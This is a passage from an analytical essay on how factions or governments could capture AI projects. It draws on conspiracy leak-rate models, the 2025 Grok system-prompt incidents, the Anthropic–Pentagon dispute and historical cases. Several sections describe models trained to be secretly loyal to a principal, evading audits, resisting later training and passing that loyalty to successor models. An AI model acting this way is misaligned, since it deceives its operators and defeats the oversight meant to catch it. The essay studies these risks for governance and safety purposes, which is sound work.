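The formula contains a mistake, though it matters little for small groups. The part in square brackets is a probability, so it can't exceed one, and the formula never gives more than one expected leak a year. By this formula, a secret known to everyone on Earth would have only a 63 per cent chance of coming out in the first year. Multiplying N by p gives a better estimate of the expected number of leaks a year. For 10,000 people at the lowest rate, the five-year chance of exposure is 18 per cent either way. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, the correction makes exposure 95 per cent likely after 1.8 years rather than 3.7.

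Grimes corrected a different error within weeks. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had been exposed eventually fell as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups whose size changes and kept the results for groups of constant size. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version but keeps the limit of one leak a year.

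A more serious problem is that Grimes could study only exposed conspiracies, which may have been unusually bad at keeping secrets. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees by the ones you notice. Suppose that for every secret like PRISM that came out within six years, nine others of the same size did not. The chance of exposure in that time would then be 10 per cent instead of 50, and the leak rate would be about a seventh of his estimate. Nobody can correct the estimate properly, because the number of undiscovered conspiracies is unknown.

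Grimes accepts that his rate may be too high for this reason, but says his other assumptions lower it. For PRISM, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people would have known about the programme. If only 300 did, the rate would be 100 times as high, and ten people would have a 2 per cent chance of exposure over five years. The estimate could therefore be far too high or far too low, and the percentages are best read as illustrations. The comparison between small and large groups is more reliable, and Grimes himself thinks that conspiracies succeed more because they are small than because their members are unusually discreet.

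An ideological faction might have a lower leak rate than he estimates if it recruits only people who share its beliefs, because the model treats everyone as equally likely to talk. But shared beliefs don't prevent accidents, and people can lose their faith, as Fuchs partly did, or fall out with their friends. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, such as the investigators who identified both Fuchs and Hall.

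One person speaking up isn't always enough. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's unreliable forensics, spent years writing hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. At an AI company, a worried engineer might report a colleague to a manager who belongs to the faction, and hear nothing more.

### Using a model for the faction's ends

A faction could avoid recruiting people by giving the work to the project's AI. Davidson and colleagues list political strategy, propaganda and finding legal weaknesses among the tasks someone seeking power could give to advanced systems. They calculate that a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do a month of human thinking in a day. With many copies, a handful of insiders could have the equivalent of a large staff. The copies would not go to a journalist unless the developers had trained them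 to report wrongdoing.

Much of this help would be useful in an ordinary office fight. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 badly misjudged how OpenAI's employees would react. A capable model might have helped them predict that reaction, find a better replacement for him, or write an explanation that people believed. Such help isn't illegitimate in itself, and employees presumably already use chatbots to draft open letters. It becomes an abuse when insiders use models or computing power the company has reserved for other work, or use a version without safeguards to deceive and manipulate their colleagues.

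There is no public case of a faction inside an AI company doing this. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the conspiracies that get exposed are a poor sample of all conspiracies. Until recently, though, models were too unreliable to replace a competent human ally for long.

Using a model has one disadvantage for conspirators. Two people can talk on a walk and leave no trace, but someone who asks a model for help has to describe at least part of what they want, and the company will have a record if it logs the request. Only access controls can stop a senior insider from turning the logging off.

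### The Grok episodes of 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best public evidence on how people inside a project can change what a model says. It answers questions on Musk's social network, X, where anyone can see the replies. In the main episodes, the company changed or blamed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany each conversation. The system prompt is much easier to edit and restore than the model's weights.

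On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Users noticed within hours and shared screenshots. The next day, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions early on the 14th, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process and broken its rules. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

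xAI did not name the person responsible. Many people suspected Musk was involved because he had often made similar claims about violence against white South Africans, but no public evidence shows who ordered or made the change. A few months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed the instruction on a new employee who had acted without approval. By xAI's own account, individual employees had twice made unauthorized changes to what Grok told a very large audience about politics.

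In early July, xAI updated Grok again. Its published instructions were now not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users again spread the posts, and xAI deleted many of them. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and eager to please. The company apologised on 12 July and blamed an update to code outside the underlying model. It said that for 16 hours, old instructions had encouraged Grok to copy the tone and views of the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones.

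This looks more like carelessness than the work of a faction. Somebody at xAI presumably wanted a bot that would offend people on the left, but it seems unlikely that anyone planned for it to praise Hitler in public.

Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July, users also found that the new version sometimes searched for Musk's posts on disputed subjects, such as the war between Israel and the Palestinians, before giving its opinion. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches and a summary of its reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour, found no instruction that would explain it, and thought it was probably unintended.

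xAI gave a similar explanation. Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, the company said, and since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company then instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead. If the explanation is right, a model can come to favour its owner's views without anyone having planned it. An investigator who finds a model favouring someone therefore can't assume a conspiracy.

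All these explanations come from xAI, and outsiders couldn't check most of them. The episodes also share the bias in Grimes's examples, because people noticed Grok when it behaved strangely in public. If an employee had made it slightly more favourable to one side of one argument, people might not have posted any screenshots. Grok's developers also chose to show its searches, and a company with something to hide could stop showing them.

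### Secret loyalty

Someone who wanted a lasting change would have to alter the model itself and hide the change. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be an executive, a state or another powerful group, so a faction would qualify. "Loyalty" here refers only to the model's behavior, not to any feelings it may or may not have.

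The definition separates secret loyalty from several similar problems. A singular loyalty is open, so employees or regulators can object to it. If a model develops a hidden goal that nobody intended, its developers have failed to control it, but nobody designed the goal to benefit a principal. Davidson and colleagues also exclude a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when it receives certain rare inputs. They use "secret loyalty" for a system that pursues its principal's interests reliably and flexibly, as a human spy would, even in situations nobody planned for.

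Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions, and the position paper mentions a deployed frontier model that fits this description. This behavior meets at most a small part of the definition of a secret loyalty, because Grok showed users its searches and there is no evidence that it would have acted for Musk in other ways, such as by helping him against his own company.

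Researchers have trained limited forms of secret loyalty into research models, and the position paper reports that these can escape some tests.

### Could a loyalty pass to later models?

Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Without that help, a secret loyalty in one chatbot would disappear when its developer replaced the model, usually within a year or so. But if an executive makes a company's research AI secretly loyal, that AI can give the next model the same loyalty and help to hide it. The first step is the hardest, because other models or employees loyal to the company might notice and object. Once secretly loyal systems do most of the development, they would help with the next change instead of reporting it.

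In time, the company might sell descendants of these systems to a government or an army that had no idea whom they served. The systems might pass every test and behave perfectly until their principal had a chance to seize power. A faction could also use such systems without attempting a coup, for example to make every future model favour its doctrine. This would be full capture of the project, though the board might still believe it was in charge.

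Leaders of AI projects are in the best position to try this. Davidson and colleagues think that foreign governments probably have some insiders at rivals' leading projects, and that a few such people could accomplish a lot with support from a state's hackers and researchers. A small faction of engineers without that support would be in a much weaker position.

There are good reasons to doubt that insiders could secretly train a loyalty into a prominent model soon. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this would take a great deal of technical work and be very difficult to do unnoticed. The deception that researchers had trained into models by then was basic and easy to discover. Auditors can observe a model's behavior in many situations and study its internal activity, and the training data may contain evidence of tampering. Audits will probably also improve.

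Training is also an imprecise way to give a model a secret loyalty. Users would notice a loyalty that appeared in the wrong conversations, as they noticed the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025. In another study that year, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had trained to write insecure computer code became hostile in unrelated conversations. Developers also keep training a model after its release, which might weaken a loyalty added earlier. The conspirators could try to make the model resist such changes, but that resistance might draw attention.

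Passing a loyalty from model to model adds another difficulty, because it has to survive each time. If it had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the next generation undetected, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting through five generations and a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten. At 99 per cent, it would still have a 90 per cent chance of lasting through ten. These figures assume that the chance is the same in each generation and independent of the others. In practice, a more capable model might be better at hiding a loyalty, but investigators who found one in any generation could then examine the others.

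The argument therefore depends on whether detection keeps up. Davidson and colleagues fear that it may not, because a company could have much stronger AI than its auditors and could refuse them access to the training data or the model's internals for security reasons. If AI systems did all the work of adding a loyalty to the model, one executive might be the only person who knew. At Grimes's lowest rate, one person has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of exposing a secret within five years. But his rates came from organisations with many people, and they exclude the chance that another AI system, or an investigator using one, would find the evidence.

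## How a government AI programme could be captured

A faction that wins over a president or minister may be able to work openly to capture a government AI programme, because these officials already have the legal power to choose the programme's leaders, vet its staff and write its contracts. Insiders who want to alter a company's model, by contrast, have to hide what they are doing from its managers.

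This makes capture hard to tell apart from ordinary politics. People elect governments to change what the state does. A new president who replaces the head of an AI programme or moves its money from safety research to weapons is exercising democratic control over it, even if a committed movement urged him to and most experts think he is wrong. As in a company, the signs of capture are secrecy and a result that nobody outside the group could undo, including a court, a legislature or the next government. The same test applies to ruling parties in one-party states and to companies that sell AI to governments.

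### Appointments and loyalty tests

In a hierarchy, a faction needs a senior post more than it needs many members, because the head of an agency can usually overrule everyone below and can fill the next level with people who share its doctrine.

In the United States, the Senate confirms the most senior officials, and civil service law protects most other staff from dismissal over their politics. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has worked to remove that protection from tens of thousands of posts that influence policy. It argues that elected leaders need officials who will carry out their decisions. Critics say presidents could use the change to replace experts with loyalists.

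That May, the government's personnel office also told agencies to ask applicants for most federal jobs how they would help advance the president's priorities. Unions called this a loyalty test, while the office said agencies would not reject applicants for leaving the question blank. The question is fair for a political adviser but worrying for an engineer whose job is to report when a model is unsafe. Loyalty tests also work badly for the factions that use them, because opportunists can give the right answers as easily as believers.

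The "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, shows how few people may be at the top. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds the vice president and the treasury secretary. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in AI.

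Trump's stated aims are to keep the country ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports Clayton's argument that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and notes that he has no background in the technology industry. Two weeks later, Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Mandatory reporting would go further than the voluntary White House accord that AI companies had signed in September.

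None of this amounts to capture, because the group coordinates policy rather than training models, and a later president could abolish it. But its known members all serve in one administration, so a faction that persuaded a few people could shape policy towards every American developer.

The Justice Department announced a related task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum says that prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department says the aim is to coordinate its work and protect American technology from misuse. Advance notice could also help officials shield a friendly company or pressure an unfriendly one, though there is no public evidence that anyone has used it that way. Congress could look for such evidence,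 and Engadget expected the Democratic majorities elected that month to investigate how technology companies had dealt with the administration (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

In China, the ruling party operates inside companies as well as ministries. Its constitution calls for a branch in any organisation with three or more Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, Party committees discuss major decisions before managers make them. Party organisations in private firms vary in influence, and some do little more than organise study sessions. The state can also buy a small stake that carries special rights. In 2021, a fund linked to the internet regulator acquired 1 per cent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models as well as TikTok. The stake gave the fund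 the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Officials present Communist Party branches in companies as a way to help the companies obey the law and serve national goals, while critics see them as a channel for political orders that shareholders can't refuse. The Party cannot capture a state programme whose official purpose is to serve the Party, although a faction within the Party could. With a private company that has commercial aims, the Party comes close to capture, even if the rules are public, when it gains lasting control over what the company's AI may do and no independent court or rival party can reverse this.

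### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. The atomic spies showed why governments need some system like this. But a faction that influences the people who grant clearances can remove opponents without winning an argument with them.

Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, lost his security clearance in 1954. After the war he chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949, they advised against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it anyway. Lewis Strauss, a supporter of the bomb who distrusted Oppenheimer, became the commission's chairman in 1953. That November, William Borden, a former congressional aide who had also campaigned for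 the bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month.

Officials had grounds for concern about Oppenheimer. His wife, his brother and several of his friends had been communists. In early 1943, a friend told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to mention the approach to security officers and then lied to them about it. Officials knew most of this when they cleared him during the war and again in 1947. By 1954, President Eisenhower had set a stricter standard for government employees, and Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission included that opposition in its charges against him.

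The hearing was unfair to Oppenheimer. Strauss chose the three panel members, and the FBI tapped telephones and gave Strauss reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The commission's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers weren't allowed to see. Edward Teller, the physicist who had argued hardest for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands.

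The panel found Oppenheimer loyal and good at keeping secrets but voted two to one against him, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission agreed four to one on 29 June, a day before his clearance would have expired. Its majority said it relied on defects in his character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. In 2022, the US energy secretary voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

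A careful official could have had honest doubts about Oppenheimer, which made the security clearance process so useful to his opponents. They had already won the argument about the hydrogen bomb. Removing him kept him out of the next argument and warned other government scientists that they might be removed too if they dissented.

A biased vetting process can shift the balance of opinion in a programme without removing everyone on one side. Suppose 100 researchers are evenly divided over a policy, and each round of reviews removes 2 per cent of its supporters and 20 per cent of its opponents. After three rounds, about 47 supporters and 26 opponents remain, giving supporters a majority of nearly two-thirds. There might be a genuine reason for each removal, such as an old debt or a relative abroad. Detecting the bias would require comparing the two groups, and officials don't keep lists of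 who supports which policy.

People who lose a clearance can usually appeal within the government, but American courts are reluctant to second-guess the decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether a denial was justified. The president has even more freedom. Joe Biden ended Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021, and Trump revoked Biden's clearance in 2025.

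Most researchers at AI companies don't need a security clearance for their daily work. If a government classified frontier research, they would all need one, and officials could reshape the workforce in a single round of vetting.

### What governments require of models

A government can influence a model's values through regulation or through its contracts to buy AI. A faction that can influence the fairly short text of either gains a say in what every supplier trains its models to do.

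Since August 2023, China has required every generative AI service offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom as the Party understands them. The rule also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The government says its aims are healthy development of the technology, national security and the public interest. Critics call the rule censorship because it prevents models from discussing the Party's record.

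A technical standard from February 2024 turned the 2023 rule into tests. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so it can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. The rule doesn't cover systems that a developer uses only internally, and the most capable models first appear as internal systems.

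The American equivalent, an order on "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025, is narrower and applies only to language models bought by federal agencies. It requires agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and says developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order cites as a reason a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Suppliers can comply in part by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results.

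Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and names no comparable doctrine on the right. They also argue that companies won't want to build one model for the government and another for everyone else, so a clause about federal purchases could change the answers the public gets. Both objections have force, but the order is public, companies can decline the business, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. It is therefore political direction rather than capture, though a president with the opposite views could use the same clause to demand opposite answers.

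### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute that began over contract terms shows what a government can do when a supplier refuses. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful uses", according to the company's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

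The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful uses to permit. Trump said he would not let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

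On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went well beyond ending Anthropic's contract. They declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws.

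In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that courts should review national security claims. But he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

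The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that overly restricted models might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according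 to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress was also considering a draft defence bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply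 chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

Each side can accuse the other of something close to capture. A few people at a private company, whom voters can't remove, had set limits on how an elected government's armed forces could use an important tool. A faction inside a supplier could use such limits to obstruct a policy it disliked. On the other side, Lin found that officials had punished a company for its opinions, and a faction in government could use that method to make every supplier comply. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and judges reviewed the government's actions. So far, this is a harsh dispute in which neither institution has taken lasting control of the other.

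*AI-Enabled Coups* describes contracts as a particularly promising safeguard, because they can give both the company and the government a veto over dangerous uses, and a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In 2026, the Pentagon couldn't change Anthropic's terms, but it could threaten the company's other business, and Anthropic says this cost it billions of dollars. A contract is a weak check on a government that can punish a supplier for refusing and then find a competitor that will accept.

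### One national project or several

Merging the leading private projects into one state project would give a faction all three of the other routes at once. The government would appoint the project's head, vet its staff and set the terms for using its models. To bring about a merger, a faction would need the president's support and probably an emergency that persuaded Congress. The companies' owners would resist, and the US Constitution entitles them to compensation if the government takes their property.

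A congressional commission has called for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Neither the Super Intelligence Force nor the Justice Department's task force merges any companies, so the debate is still about a proposal. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

Supporters of a single project expect it to be safer for two main reasons. First, competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single Western project would have no Western competitor. With everyone's chips pooled, it might also get far enough ahead of China to slow down when the work became most dangerous. Second, it would be easier to secure, because a government could defend it with its best people and thieves would have fewer places to attack. Some supporters add that each independent project is another chance for a catastrophic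 mistake.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that merging projects would reduce racing or improve security. Regulation could restrain competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine one another's systems and want to look responsible. China might respond to an American merger with one of its own, which would intensify the race. A single project would be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

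The stronger objection concerns power. When there are several projects, each has the skill and the incentive to expose a competitor's misconduct. Davidson and colleagues point out that a single project could know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so nobody outside could check its models. The project couldn't reliably check them either, because the AI systems it used for the audit might share the same loyalty. Competing projects could use their own models to monitor one another's in important settings. If every ministry and army unit relied on one supplier, a hidden flaw in its models would affect them all.

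Merging several AI projects into one could make it less likely that a faction captures any project, but much more likely that it captures all of them. Suppose each of five independent projects has a 10 per cent chance of capture. The chance that a faction captures at least one is 41 per cent, but the chance that it captures all five is only one in 100,000. If one merged project had the same 10 per cent chance, total capture would be 10,000 times as likely. A faction that wants to release a dangerous model needs only one project, while a faction that wants to keep the best AI from everyone else would need all of them, or one project with a long lead. Real projects wouldn't be fully independent, since a government could put the same pressure on all five through vetting and contracts.

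Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It is more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. This uncertainty matters because a merger would be hard to reverse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, if progress then accelerated enough.

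### Making a single project harder to capture

Davidson and colleagues would avoid a merger unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. If a government went ahead, they would want it to centralise as little as possible. They prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the models the project trained. Forethought suggests that companies could adapt these models and compete for customers, so that more people outside the project would still have access to good AI.

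They also want several bodies to oversee the project, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* goes further and drafts a treaty for a project that countries would run together. Within the project, no official should be able to make too many decisions alone. Formal rules would require the AI to follow the law, forbid anyone to use it for a person's or party's political gain, and guarantee several groups access to its strongest capabilities.

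Davidson and colleagues propose that several independent AI projects supply military systems, and that no single person command enough of these systems to stage a coup. Militaries could require senior officers to command large groups of autonomous weapons through human subordinates, or require several people to approve any order to such a group. Weapons would also need a remote off-switch that worked even if the AI inside them had a hidden loyalty.

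If these rules had applied to personnel, Oppenheimer's case would have been harder to arrange, because Strauss would have needed agreement from people he hadn't chosen. But a leader could appoint allies to several oversight bodies, and secrecy laws could keep legislators from learning enough to object. Forethought also concedes the deeper problem that a state project would share its products only because of a policy its leaders could reverse, whereas a company shares them because it would lose customers if it didn't. Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to stopping such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enough power.

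### When an elected leader removes the constraints

In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security. He alone gains access to a huge AI workforce that is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and law. With its help, his party wins landslide elections. He then uses AI to watch the population and to bring lawsuits against selected opponents. His systems attack the country's infrastructure, and he blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. He dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and few people are in a position to resist.

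The early steps resemble ordinary government. Elected leaders reorganise agencies, hire good strategists and win elections, sometimes by large margins. The attack and the false accusation are plainly criminal, but by then the courts and the opposition may be too weak to respond, so anyone who waited for an obvious crime before calling it capture would be too late. An earlier warning would be the leader denying AI like his own to the people whose job was to check him.

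Parts of this could happen without a single project or a plan to seize power. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against opponents and ignore the same offences by allies. Officials who would have leaked or refused an improper order could lose their jobs to AI systems loyal only to the leader. If taxes on AI companies paid for most of the state, leaders would also have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

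The full scenario depends on three large assumptions. The leader's AI has to be far better than anything the opposition can buy, which was not true of the models on sale in 2026. It also has to win over voters who distrust him, and the people who run the agency have to keep quiet. A committed faction around the leader would make their silence easier to secure.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strategic AI widely or, if public release is too dangerous, with representatives of every political party. Before voting on a new emergency law, legislators could then ask a system as good as the president's what the law would allow him to do.

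## What works against ideologues

People mostly remember the committed minorities that won. In January 1919, German communists in Berlin tried to repeat what the Bolsheviks had done in Petrograd fourteen months earlier, and soldiers and volunteer militias crushed them in about a week. Hungary's communists took power that March and lost it after 133 days. Hitler's first attempt, the 1923 Munich putsch, collapsed the next day. All three groups failed despite having doctrine, discipline and members who were prepared to die.

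In their essay on ideological fanaticism, David Althaus and his co-authors write that successful violent power grabs by fanatics are surprisingly common, and point out that most fanatical rulers came to power through a coup or a revolution. But this counts only the fanatics who succeeded. If a hundred fanatical groups attempt a coup and five succeed, all five rulers will have come to power that way, even though 95 attempts failed. To judge the danger to an AI project, we need the success rate among the groups that tried.

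### How often committed groups win

Nobody has such a figure for companies, but there is one for terrorist groups, whose members are about as committed as people get. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, a study for the research institute RAND, followed 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. At the end of that period, 244 were still active and 136 had splintered, meaning that their members had gone on to fight for other groups. The remaining 268 had ended, and Jones and Libicki assigned each ending one main cause:

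| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|
| It turned to non-violent politics | 43% |
| Police or intelligence agencies broke it up | 40% |
| It achieved its goals | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

About 27 groups won, which is 10 per cent of the 268 and 4 per cent of all 648. Even this overstates their success, because the full RAND study also counts groups whose goals were met without their help. Several Armenian groups, for instance, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent. No religious group won. According to *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), RAND's short summary of the findings, groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while groups with under 1,000 rarely won.

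The true success rate may be even lower. Until 1998, the database behind the study recorded only international attacks, so it probably missed many domestic groups that failed early. But a group that turns to politics hasn't necessarily lost. RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly two years later.

These percentages don't transfer to an AI company. Terrorists attack civilians, which turns the public and the police against them, whereas a faction of engineers may break no law that anyone notices. The engineers also start inside the institution with authorised access, which most terrorist groups never gain. A group of a thousand is tiny compared with a state but would be nearly a fifth of Anthropic's staff. The study is mainly useful as evidence that devotion isn't enough, since about 19 in 20 of these groups had not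 won by 2006.

The finding about goals probably transfers better. Groups with narrow goals, such as changing one policy, were more likely to reach a settlement than groups that wanted to remake society. The Google employees who objected to Project Maven wanted the company to drop one contract, and management could agree to that. Management would have much less to offer a faction that wanted permanent control over a model's values.

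### What dogma costs in technical work

A faction that took over a frontier AI project would then have to keep it at the frontier. Althaus and his co-authors expect fanatics to be bad at this because they drive away talented people, reject evidence that contradicts their doctrine, and have few allies, since they regard rival fanatics as enemies and moderates as corrupt. The Islamic State, for example, wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little military value, because it was the prophesied site of the final battle.

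Fanatics can get around these handicaps. They can exempt a useful field from the doctrine so its specialists can follow the evidence, and they can steal what more open societies invent. They can also cooperate with ideological enemies, as Hitler and Stalin did for almost two years. But their lack of scruples helps them less in a laboratory than in a street fight. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan carried out experiments on prisoners that no democracy would have allowed, but the essay finds no large advantage that either country got from them.

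### "German Physics" and the German bomb

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both German Nobel laureates in physics, supported the Nazis and campaigned for a "German Physics" free of what they called Jewish influence. They attacked Einstein's theory of relativity and much of modern theoretical physics. Althaus and his co-authors attribute the failure of Germany's nuclear programme partly to this rejection of "Jewish physics". If they were right, it would be a clear example of a regime failing to get a decisive weapon because of its own ideology.

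The evidence for this is weak. Nazi officials had mixed views of the campaign against "Jewish science" and in the end ignored it, according to Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein’s "Jewish Science" [Excerpt]*. The campaign did keep Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, from a professorship in Munich, which went in 1939 to an aerodynamics specialist with approved opinions. But the army recruited Heisenberg that same year to work on uranium.

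Heisenberg also understood the basic idea of the bomb. The historian Mark Walker shows from the wartime reports that Heisenberg identified uranium-235 as a potential explosive and clearly distinguished a bomb from a reactor (Walker 2018, *Bombe oder Reaktor?*). Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who investigated the German project for the Americans, had thought its scientists didn't know what they were doing. Walker rejected both that view and the claim, which goes back to Heisenberg, that they had not been working on a weapon (Walker 1990, *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*).

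Reed (2025), reviewing Mark Walker's latest book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists more ordinary causes of the failure, including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. By early 1942, the army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. An article on HistoryNet describes the regime as a mess of competing bureaucracies, which Hitler kept divided so that he alone could settle their disputes. Yet Wernher von Braun persuaded the regime to pour resources into ballistic missiles, so someone who pushed hard enough could overcome the disorder.

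Ideology did more harm by driving people out. The regime began dismissing Jewish academics in 1933. Hans Bethe lost his post at Tübingen and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated in March 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than physicists had assumed. British and American committees took the work further, and by the end of 1941 they understood the problem much better than the Germans did.

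Fear of Germany also helped motivate American spending on the atomic bomb. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project. Few people would have worried about a uranium project in a friendly democracy.

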